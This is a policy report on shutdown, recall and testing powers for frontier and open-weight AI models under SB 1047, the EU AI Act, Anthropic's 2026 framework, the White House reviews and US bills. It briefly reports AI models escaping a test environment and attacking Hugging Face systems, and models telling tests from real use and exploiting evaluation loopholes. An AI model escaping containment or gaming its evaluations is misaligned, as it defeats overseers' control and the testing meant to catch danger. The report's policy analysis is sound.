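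"A person" might also have meant only the developer, which Wiener said was his intent. Transformer's *Wiener* reported his assurance that the shutdown duty applied only to models in the developer's possession, and his promise to clarify this in an amendment. But the April definition did not require the narrower reading, and a company about to spend $100 million on training would not want to depend on a senator's assurance.

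### Why open-source developers saw a ban

Supporters of open models worried that only closed models could meet the shutdown requirement, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. The essay *SB 1047*, in the newsletter Accountable AI, called the bill's original language "incompatible with open models" because developers do not control what happens after someone else takes the code. Jeremy Howard sent his objections, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), to the bill's authors in April, a year after he had begun arguing against licensing.

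The April version left one way to publish a very large model. A developer could claim a "limited duty exemption", which removed the shutdown duty, if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included making it significantly easier to build a weapon that causes mass casualties, or to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to account for changes others might later make to the model and certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury.

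SB 1047 did not ban open release in general. It covered no model that was public at the time, because the most advanced of those had used about a tenth of the computing power in the bill's definition of a covered model. But a developer could publish a future covered model only if it was confident that nobody could make the model dangerous. Few companies would have sworn to that.

The California Chamber of Commerce went further and called the exemption a "perpetual catch-22" that would stop companies from training frontier models. It argued that a developer had to test a model to know whether it qualified, but could not train the model until it knew. This was an exaggeration, because a developer without an exemption could still train a model if it met the bill's safety duties, and the exemption could come later. However, one of those duties was the full shutdown, which was easy enough until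 a company published its weights and impossible afterward.

Wiener defended the bill at Y Combinator, a San Francisco start-up investor. Many companies there build on open-weight models because they cannot afford to train their own. "My goal is not to shut down open source," he said, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. Critics there replied that the bill would shut down open source for the largest models. They also feared that legal liability would discourage companies such as Meta from publishing weights. Redefining a shutdown would do less to answer this second objection.

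### How the duty shrank

Legislators tried several ways of describing the copies that a developer could be expected to stop.

| Version | What a full shutdown had to stop | When a fine-tuned model became the fine-tuner's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | All copies and derivatives in the possession of "a person" | Never |
| 5 June | Copies held by the original developer or a computing-cluster operator, except under standard public licences | Above 25% of the original training compute |
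| Committee text, 18 June | The covered model, and derivatives that the developer controls | At 3 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Final, August | Only models and derivatives that the developer controls | At 3 × 10²⁵ operations and a cost above $10 million |

The 5 June version excluded models that people had received under a licence that was neither granted at the licensor's discretion nor separately negotiated. This described the usual open-source arrangement, in which anyone may take the model on the same published terms. A gated release might not have qualified. Meta, for example, used its own discretion to decide which researchers could have the first LLaMA.

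The same version limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It also dropped the clause about models with similar performance, which critics feared would bring smaller models under the bill as technology improved.

In *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the shutdown duty a source of "constant consternation" for the open-source community. The committee replaced the reference to licences with a test of control. It explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran the model, so the model itself would not need one. It wrote that open-source developers could "rest easy" that the models they downloaded would contain no permanent kill switch.

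In an earlier draft of SB 1047, the definition of a full shutdown applied the words "controlled by a developer" to derivatives but not to the covered model itself. The legislature applied them to both before it passed the bill. In the final text, a full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model and shutting down a covered model controlled by a developer and all derivatives controlled by a developer.

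### Whether the amendment answered the critics

Under the natural reading of the August text, given in *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a developer that has released a model's weights has no duty to be able to shut down other people's copies, because it does not control them. A start-up that had downloaded the model could have kept it running even if the developer shut down its own service.

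Fei-Fei Li, a director of Stanford University's Human-Centered AI Institute, nevertheless argued that the bill would "shackle open-source development". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, she thought developers would be unlikely to build on models that someone could disable under the shutdown duty. Wiener pointed to the amendments limiting key duties to models the developer controls, and to the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. His answer is convincing for downloaded copies. Li's point is stronger for companies that use a hosted model, but they already depend on the developer, as Anthropic's customers discovered in June 2026.

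The final bill did not define control. A developer clearly controls copies on its own servers but not a copy on a student's computer, and a copy run by a commercial host may be somewhere in between. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3, for instance, require large hosts to make a separate agreement with the company before using the model commercially. If that agreement let Moonshot order a host to stop, a court might have decided that Moonshot controlled the host's copy. Developers who wanted to avoid the duty would then have had a reason to leave such powers out of their contracts.

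The critics' worry about liability also remained after the amendments. The final bill prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would "cause or materially enable" a critical harm, such as mass casualties. The developer had to test for that risk before release and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, accounting in both cases for changes made by others. For open weights, the bill had therefore moved from requiring an impossible shutdown switch to regulating the decision to publish.

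Whether this amounted to a ban depended on the test results. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's model had not materially helped to cause. These exclusions put into legal terms the idea of marginal risk, which critics of licensing had wanted regulators to use. A developer with evidence like OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, which found little added danger, would have had a reasonable defence, and a much stronger one than a developer that had not tried to remove its model's safeguards before publishing.

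### Who becomes responsible after fine-tuning

SB 1047 also had to settle when a modified model stops being the original developer's responsibility. Under the April text, a model had to be "entirely independently trained" to avoid counting as a derivative, so no amount of fine-tuning could shift responsibility away from the original developer. The June text introduced a 25% threshold, meant to move responsibility to anyone who had done a substantial share of the work. By August, the threshold combined a fixed amount of computing with a fixed cost.

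Nathan Calvin explained the final rule in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which he wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning was not a developer and had no obligations, and no agency could change the $10 million threshold. Only a person's own fine-tuning counted, because someone who downloads an open-weight model may not know how much computing power others have already used on it.

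Suppose that a company trains a model with slightly more than 10²⁶ operations for slightly more than $100 million and publishes the weights. At that price, 10²⁵ operations cost about $10 million. The bill would then have treated three users of the weights as follows:

- A hospital that spends $5,000 on fine-tuning has no obligations.
- A software company that spends $20 million on 2 × 10²⁵ operations is above the cost threshold but below the computing threshold, so it is not a developer either.
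- A rival laboratory that spends $40 million on 4 × 10²⁵ operations has created a new covered model. It needs its own safety protocol and must be able to shut down the copies it controls.

The text of SB 1047 did not quite keep the original developer responsible in the first two cases, although the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that it did, and supporters of the bill generally explained it that way. The August definition of a derivative covered copies fine-tuned below the computing threshold at a cost that "exceeds ten million dollars". The software company's model fits that description. The hospital's does not, so, taken literally, it was neither a covered model nor a derivative of one.

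This was probably a drafting mistake. The committee's June definition had no minimum cost, and the legislature seems to have inserted the $10 million figure in one place too many when it added the new threshold. The mistake would have mattered because people remove a model's safeguards through cheap fine-tuning. A court could have relied instead on the developer's duty to test for the effects of later modifications, which had no minimum cost, but it would still have had to choose between the words of the definition and the evident purpose of the bill.

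The Assembly committee had a more basic doubt about the rule. The original developer had to answer for the safety of its model under any fine-tuning that used less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, almost a third of the computing used to train the smallest covered model. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote. It cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's own statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. If those figures are right, a user can noticeably change a model with about one 65-millionth as much data as its original training used.

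A threshold based on computing works well for identifying who did most of the work on a model, but not for identifying who made it dangerous, since that may take very little work. A much lower threshold would impose the duties of a frontier developer on hospitals and hobbyists, who could not meet them. SB 1047 left the burden with the original developer, which at least has the money and expertise to test the model before release, although it may never learn what users do with it afterwards.

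### A switch without a regulator to press it

Even for hosted models, SB 1047 differed from an aviation grounding because it would not have let a state official directly order a shutdown. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and to describe in their own safety protocols when they would do so. Developers would also have had to consider beforehand whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, which is a sensible precaution if a power company or hospital depends on the model.

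SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General sue a developer that violated it. The June version expressly allowed courts to order a full shutdown or the deletion of a model and its weights, but the August amendments removed both from the list of remedies. Courts could still have issued an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it), and Calvin described the standard for one as high but reachable when truly necessary. So a judge might have ordered a shutdown after a lawsuit, whereas the FAA can issue an emergency order by itself and defend it afterwards.

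The penalties were larger than those for breaking a model's licence terms. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, and up to 30% for a later violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. Penalties of this size could have influenced a developer's decision to publish a model, but they could not have recovered copies that others had already downloaded.

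Apart from some rules protecting whistleblowers, SB 1047 would have imposed duties only on developers and the operators of large computing clusters, not on someone who merely ran a downloaded model. If a developer had discovered a serious danger six months after publishing its weights, it could have shut down its own service and warned everyone else. A bank that ignored the warning would not have violated SB 1047, whereas an airline that flies an aircraft in breach of an airworthiness directive commits a new violation with every flight.

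The bill narrowed this gap slightly by placing duties on the operators of computing clusters. It defined a cluster as a set of linked machines that could be used for training and could perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster that just met this definition, running at full theoretical speed, would take about 12 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, payment details and internet addresses. The operator also had to be able to shut down the machines the customer was using to "train or operate" models.

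This duty applied no matter who had made the model, so the operator of a large cluster could have shut down a modified open-weight model even though the original developer could not. But the duty covered only enormous customers, which left out a criminal who rented or owned a few processors. The bill also had no rule about when an operator had to carry out a shutdown.

### The Commission's power under Article 93

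The EU AI Act is worded more like product safety law. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that providers, the companies responsible for general-purpose models, take steps to comply with the Act, take measures to reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*.

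A company that publishes weights free of charge can still be subject to this power. The Act's definition of making a model available, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, covers supplying it to the Union market as part of a business, even if the supplier charges nothing. That seems to include a company that gives a model away to attract customers for its paid service, but it may not include an amateur who uploads one as a hobby.

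The Commission can investigate before it uses Article 93. *Article 91* (AI Act Service Desk) lets it request documents and information. *Article 92* (AI Act Service Desk) lets its AI Office evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to help, and ask the provider for access to the model, including its source code. Some of this is easier with published weights than with a hosted model, because the AI Office can download and test the model without waiting for the company.

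The Commission can request mitigation of a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at Union level. Under the Act, a systemic risk comes from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread widely, with significant effects on the Union market, public health, safety or society as a whole. The clause on withdrawal and recall adds no such condition to the general requirement that a request be necessary and appropriate. The most drastic measure oddly has the least specific test, though a request without good evidence would be hard to defend as necessary.

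The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This resembles the way Anthropic and US officials settled the Fable 5 dispute, with the useful difference that the power, the possible measures and the effect of a settlement are all in a published law. (Article 93 sets no penalty for refusing a request, since the Act has a separate chapter on penalties.)

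### What recall can mean for published weights

For ordinary products, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall brings back what customers already have. A maker of faulty toasters can ask shops to return their stock and can offer buyers refunds. Some buyers will keep their toasters, but they can't make copies of them.

A provider that has published weights can restrict or withdraw them by taking the files offline, shutting down its hosted version and refusing new licences. But other people may have posted copies elsewhere, as they did with the first LLaMA, and the provider would have to pursue those one by one.

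A full recall would require every holder to delete the weights. The provider could ask them to do so, and if it had kept a list of the organisations using the model, as the Apertus project tries to do, it could write to them directly. Most companies with lawyers would probably cooperate. The provider could also offer a safer replacement, which would serve some of the purpose of a refund. But it cannot make a private holder comply or check whether a holder has deleted the files, so the Commission could realistically expect no more than a diligent attempt.

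Part of the difficulty is that the Commission sends a request under Article 93 to the provider, and the article itself creates no duty for a hospital or private individual with a copy of the model. An airworthiness directive, by contrast, binds whoever operates the aircraft. If the provider of an open-weight model disappeared, the Commission would have nobody to send its request to, but existing copies of the model would still work.

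Restricting a model would be much more useful before its weights are published. During the eleven days when Kimi K3 was only a hosted model, a regulator with power over Moonshot could have asked it to withhold the weights. The Commission could not have used Article 93 for this, because Moonshot published the weights on 27 July 2026, six days before the article began to apply. Even if it had applied, the Commission would have been dealing with a company in Beijing. If Moonshot had agreed to publish the weights only outside the Union, Europeans could have obtained a copy from another country within hours.

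The Union's voluntary guidance also focuses mostly on the period before release. The Union published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code acknowledges that misuse of open-weight models is hard to monitor after release, so it encourages their developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the people who will build on the model.

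This makes the quality of testing decisive, but the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that reliable testing before deployment had become harder. Models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability may go unnoticed. If someone discovers it after the weights are public, the Commission could only ask the provider under Article 93 to stop distributing the model.

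### A small change to a 10²⁵ model

The EU AI Act's computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of SB 1047's. Suppose a European company uses 10²⁵ operations to train a model on 13 trillion tokens, then publishes the weights. A small firm fine-tunes the model on 200,000 tokens and removes its refusals, perhaps unintentionally. If each token takes as much computing in fine-tuning as in the original training, the firm has used about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

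SB 1047 would not have required anyone to be able to shut down either model, because the original is too small to be a covered model. The firm's contribution would also have been negligible by any of the bill's standards. The June version set the threshold at a quarter of the original model's computing, which here would be 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 16 million times what the firm used.

Under Article 93, the Commission could ask the original company to withdraw its model. Even if the company complied the same day, the firm's modified version would keep running on the firm's own machine. The company can't delete that version and may not know it exists. The Commission could use Article 93 against the firm only if the firm counted as a provider itself, and the Commission would still have to find out who had modified the model. If the firm had shared its version by then, other people could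 keep using it after the firm stopped.

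## The aviation-style proposals of 2026 and the exemption for open weights

SB 1047 and the EU AI Act place the duty to stop a model on its developer, so neither can do much about copies that other people hold. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an American regulator modelled on the FAA, and his plan has the same gap. The White House rejected mandatory licensing that month and in August left open-weight models out of its voluntary reviews. Members of Congress have written several bills since then, most of them covering models before release.

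### A regulator modelled on the FAA

On 10 June, the day after his company released Claude Fable 5, Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compared the most capable AI models to cars, aircraft and drugs. Modern economies depend on all of these, but they can kill large numbers of people if someone designs or operates them badly. He wanted frontier models to go through technical testing and auditing, as aircraft do, and the release of any model that falls short of high safety standards to be "blocked or reversed".

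Anthropic had previously asked for much less. In 2023 and 2024, Amodei wrote, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law could have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety practices, such as California's SB 53. He thought the evidence had changed by 2026, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview had proved so good at finding software vulnerabilities. He also expected the aircraft comparison to hold only for now. If the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear weapons material, he wrote, governments may need more aggressive rules.

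Amodei's plan has rough counterparts to the type certificate and the FAA's power to revoke it, but none to the aircraft register, the pilot's certificate or the airline's operating certificate. These gaps hardly matter for a hosted model, because the developer usually runs it too and can reverse a release by switching off the service. The essay does not mention open-weight models, and it is unclear what reversing the release of one would mean.

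OpenAI had published a blueprint for a federal law eight days earlier. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined it provision by provision for the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank. The blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release, but CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan contrasts this with Anthropic's plan, which includes the power to block or reverse a release. The difference matters most for open weights, because an evaluation that finishes after release comes too late for them.

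### What Anthropic's framework requires

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published with the essay and written mainly for the US federal government, gives the details. The rules would apply to a company that trains models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is the same as the EU's. The financial tests would exempt universities and most start-ups. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

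Developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make any of the other three worse. They would publish the results, report on their overall risks at least every six months, and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to bring in at least one evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models, and publish a review that includes any disagreements with the developer. A company that chooses its own evaluator has a reason to choose a lenient one. Anthropic suggests that government agencies could rate the evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. Ideally, it would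 like a government agency to be able to do the evaluations itself.

Anthropic is less definite about enforcement and offers a range of options. A government agency could act if the required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the evaluation found that a model "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, or stop the developer from deploying more covered models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could require restrictions on the use of models already deployed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a web page summarising the plan, says this authority would go beyond current law and the proposals then before Congress.

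The framework also lists ways to prevent abuse of these powers. Congress could require the agency to go to court for every remedy except temporary measures against imminent catastrophes. Those measures would lapse unless a judge upheld them. Congress could also confine the agency to the listed violations and give developers fast judicial review. An agency that had to sue first would be weaker than the FAA. Two days after Anthropic published these ideas, the government issued its unexplained order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

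### How the framework would treat open weights

The framework never mentions open-weight models either, which is surprising because the best of them trailed the best closed models by only a few months. The framework's general rules would still affect them, though much would depend on how an agency or court interpreted wording that suits hosted models.

Publishing weights would probably count as deployment, but the framework does not define the word. The six-monthly risk reports must cover the models a developer "serves externally", which describes a hosted service better than a file for download. The rule on system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks, fits open weights better. A developer must publish a system card if it deploys a model under materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability. When Moonshot published Kimi K3's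 weights, users could run the model without any protections that Moonshot's service had provided, so the download might have needed its own system card.

The test of risk "as deployed" could matter much more. An evaluator can pass a hosted model because the developer monitors requests and blocks dangerous answers. The same weights, offered for download, would have to pass without that protection, and a careful evaluator would also assume that someone will remove the model's refusals. Open-weight models would therefore face a stricter standard at the same level of capability, although no clause explicitly requires this. Anderljung and colleagues reached a similar result in 2023 by explicitly treating publication as deployment.

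Other provisions make little sense for open weights. Developers must protect their weights from theft because, Anthropic writes, a model is not safe if someone can steal or quietly copy it. Congress would more likely apply this duty only while a developer keeps the weights secret, although read literally it would prohibit publishing any covered model. Critical safety incidents include the "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of a model's weights. Most open-weight licences authorise modification, so removing the safeguards may not count as a reportable incident until catastrophic harm follows.

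### Anthropic, Moonshot and a small firm

Anthropic would certainly meet the revenue test. In August, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, 130 times the threshold. Its leading models almost certainly exceed the computing threshold too. Every remedy in the framework would work against Anthropic, because it can restrict or withdraw its hosted models within hours.

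Moonshot uses about 20,000 Nvidia chips under an agreement with Alibaba, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible speed for a recent data-centre chip, together they would perform 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks. Moonshot could therefore easily exceed the computing threshold.

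The developer might not meet either financial test. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips would cost about $350 million a year. Salaries and other computing might or might not bring the total to $1 billion, and some of that money would go to serving customers rather than research. The framework could exempt the developer of a leading open-weight model because it built the model cheaply.

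If the rules did cover Moonshot, an American agency could fine it or ban it from deploying new models in the United States. The agency might have trouble collecting a fine from a company in Beijing, but the ban would threaten Moonshot's sales to American customers. An order restricting K3 would affect Moonshot's own service but not the copies other people run.

If a ten-person firm fine-tuned K3, removed its refusals and sold access to the result, it would fall far below the financial thresholds and would not have to test the model, report on it or hire an evaluator. The agency could not order the firm to stop under this framework, because the remedies depend on violations by covered developers. The framework also does not expressly make Moonshot responsible for such changes, whereas SB 1047 tried to keep the original developer responsible after low-cost fine-tuning.

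For a larger company, coverage could depend on who counts as having trained the model. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the basis for its coding model, according to a congressional report described in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). Such a company might meet a financial test but use far fewer than 10²⁵ operations for its own part of the training. The framework does not specify whether Moonshot's part would count too.

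### Anthropic's answer in July

By late July, after K3's release, some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. People accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business. Anthropic replied, in a statement written in Amodei's voice, that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good, because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them.

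Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. This danger does not depend on whether the weights are public, and the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to an army. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will behave dangerously. He thinks open-weight models may carry a higher risk of this because they are hard to guard and monitor and nobody can withdraw them. But he argued that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

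He wants to counter the first danger with tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and the second with mandatory pre-release testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. This fills part of the gap in the June framework by making clear that open-weight models would also have to pass the tests.

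He also conceded that testing "would need to be global", so the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to it. He thinks it may agree to testing for biological weapons risks, because China also has an interest in keeping AI from helping people make such weapons. Without an agreement, an American agency could stop OpenAI or Meta from publishing a dangerous model but could not stop Moonshot. The restriction would still delay the release of dangerous models, but the United States would lose some of its own open-weight industry.

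Mandatory testing is different from a ban, but a developer whose open-weight model fails the test is not allowed to publish it. If evaluators assume that users will remove the safeguards, many very capable models could fail as downloads even though they would pass as hosted services. A rule that treats open and closed models alike might then leave only closed models at the frontier.

### The charge of regulatory capture

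That outcome would suit Anthropic, which sells access to hosted models. David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former AI czar, accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture by using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. According to Kahn, Sacks warned that a "DMV for AI" (after the department of motor vehicles, the state office that registers cars and licenses drivers) would leave models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China, which would not accept the same constraints.

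Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the largest AI companies and favour smaller competitors, by exempting developers below certain levels of revenue, spending or capability. He wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. He also thought open models only partly prevent the concentration of power, because training and running them still takes a lot of computing.

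The exemptions work well for small start-ups, but they do not help a large competitor such as Meta, which might want to publish a model that evaluators would allow only as a hosted service. They also end just as a growing company becomes a serious rival. Khan makes this criticism of OpenAI's blueprint, comparing its audits and evaluations to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier.

There is also evidence against the charge. A company that mainly wanted protection from cheap Chinese models could have supported the ban that Amodei rejected. Anthropic also asked for government power over its own products, though it may have believed it was better prepared for regulation than its rivals. Anthropic's motives do not determine whether testing would work, but they are a good reason to let someone else write the standards.

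Kahn sides mostly with Amodei and points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison is loose, because a restaurant does not need billions of dollars to open and AI has few frontier developers even without regulation. Sacks's DMV comparison is flawed because a DMV deals with owners and drivers, while Anthropic's framework deals only with developers. Under a real DMV for AI, the ten-person firm would have to register its version of K3 and get a licence to run it.

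### The industry letter

Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July. The letter urged American policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the leaders in closed models, had not signed and had the most to gain from a crackdown.

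The list then grew quickly. A later version published by Microsoft included Amazon and the chipmaker AMD. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports 235 signatories by 2 August, including OpenAI, and credits Microsoft with organising the letter. Microsoft eventually closed the list at more than 270. Three years earlier, it had proposed licensed data centres, which would have left little room for open weights.

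The signatories had commercial interests too. Companies that sell chips and other hardware gain when people want to run more models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted about Nvidia. Cloud companies can charge customers for running a model without having paid to develop it.

The letter concedes the main difficulty for a regulator: "Once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control". It adds that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But the signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to find and fix weaknesses. They expect outside researchers to find flaws in open models and develop safeguards, as programmers do with open-source software. They also warn that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points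 of failure.

The letter's signatories want the government to expand access to computing and shared data, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They do not explain when a restriction would stop being premature, or whether mandatory testing before release would count as a premature restriction. Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its points about competition and customers' control over their own technology. He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

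### Defence against hackers and against viruses

The signatories' argument is strongest in cybersecurity. A company can use a model to search its own software and repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. Defenders can do this with a hosted model instead of public weights, but a government or developer may cut off their access, as the June order did to Anthropic's trusted partners. Kahn reports that the British government has since begun to study the possible harms of losing access to leading American models, including greater exposure to cyberattacks.

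In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which reportedly used an open model against the attack. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off during its evaluation. The attack supports the signatories' warning that closed models can be dangerous too. If Hugging Face did use an open model in its defence, the case also shows a victim benefiting from one, though Hugging Face has an obvious interest in open models. A single case cannot show whether open models would help defenders more than attackers overall.

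Open models also tend to lag behind the best closed ones, so they give defenders somewhat less than the comparable ability the letter promises. And the benefit depends on how quickly people install security fixes. A hospital that takes six months to update its computers gains little if attackers can use the same model to find the flaw in a day.

Amodei's greatest doubt concerns biology, where he fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. A software company can send one repair to millions of machines over the internet, but to defend against a virus, scientists must find and test a vaccine, and factories must then make enough doses for everyone. The signatories take their examples of defence from cybersecurity and do not discuss biological weapons.

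Amodei presents this asymmetry as a worry to investigate through testing before release. Testing can show how much a model helps an attacker, but it is less useful for judging how well a country could respond. The second half of Anthropic's framework addresses that response. It recommends that companies that make DNA to order screen requests and verify suspicious customers, and that governments monitor for new pathogens and store reusable respirators for essential workers. For software, it recommends that the government handle 10 to 100 times as many vulnerability reports, each within seven days. Unlike the framework's rules for developers, these measures would work just as well against someone using an open-weight model with no identifiable operator.

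### The White House exemption

The Trump administration had chosen voluntary cooperation before Amodei published his essay. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers may give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

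By early August officials had completed the framework for these reviews, and on 4 August they discussed it with technology companies at the White House. Press reports agreed that the reviews would exempt open-weight models, but they described the exemption differently. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in POLITICO's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the reviews would focus on the best products of US developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. The Bloomberg story in The Straits Times began by reporting that officials had told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not face testing. It later described the exemption as covering open-weight models in general.

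If the exemption covers all open-weight models, an American company can avoid the review by publishing its weights, the only form of release that cannot be reversed. If it covers only Chinese models, Meta would face a review that Moonshot would not. POLITICO's account and most of Bloomberg's wording suggest that it covers all open-weight models. Outsiders could not check this because the White House had not published the framework, and Bloomberg's sources thought it might stay private.

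The exemption had limited practical effect. The programme was voluntary, so Moonshot could have declined to take part anyway, and CAISI had already tested K3 in July without it. Bloomberg noted that the decision was still a setback for Amodei, who wanted mandatory testing for both kinds of model.

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended the light approach the same week. He said a regulatory regime would strangle development and be obsolete within 48 hours of completing its own procedures, and that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. The FAA faces a milder version of this problem, since aircraft designs change over years and AI models over months. His objection to slow rules does not explain why a voluntary review should skip the models the government can do least about after release. One possible reason is that open-weight models were still less capable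 than the best American ones, as Dahlkamp and colleagues noted.

The administration has also considered a more formal regulator. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the body through which the American securities industry supervises brokers. AI companies would have a significant say over the new regulator's safety reviews. It was unclear in August whether the regulator would be part of the same programme, or how it would treat published weights.

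### Published weights in the federal bills

The American AI Security Act comes closest to mandatory testing of the kind Amodei wants. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 18 September. Mills reports that the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) full access to their most powerful models before release, so that the agency could assess how useful the models would be for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

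Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require AI companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, and developers could challenge such a decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed these terms from a Reuters report in mid-September, when the senators had not published the bill's text.

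The FRONTIER Act relies more on transparency. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), it would require developers of frontier models to disclose details of those models, plan for severe risks, tell the government when something goes wrong and let outside organisations check their work. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up pre-deployment testing and voluntary incident reporting.

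The AI Kill Switch Act deals mainly with systems that are already dangerous. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to take emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

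| Proposal | What would happen before release | What could happen to published weights | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Mandatory NSA review | No recall power reported | Introduced 18 September; no floor vote by 20 September |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | The government could block unsafe models | No recall power reported | Under negotiation in mid-September |
| FRONTIER Act | Published risk plans and independent review | Incident reports, but no recall power reported | Introduced 23 July; under revision in November |
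| Secure AI Development Act | Testing | Voluntary incident reports | Introduced 21 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not its main purpose | Emergency orders to companies | Introduced 23 July |
| Anthropic's framework | Independent evaluation, with options for blocking a model | Restrictions that the developer would have to carry out | A company's proposal, not a bill in Congress |

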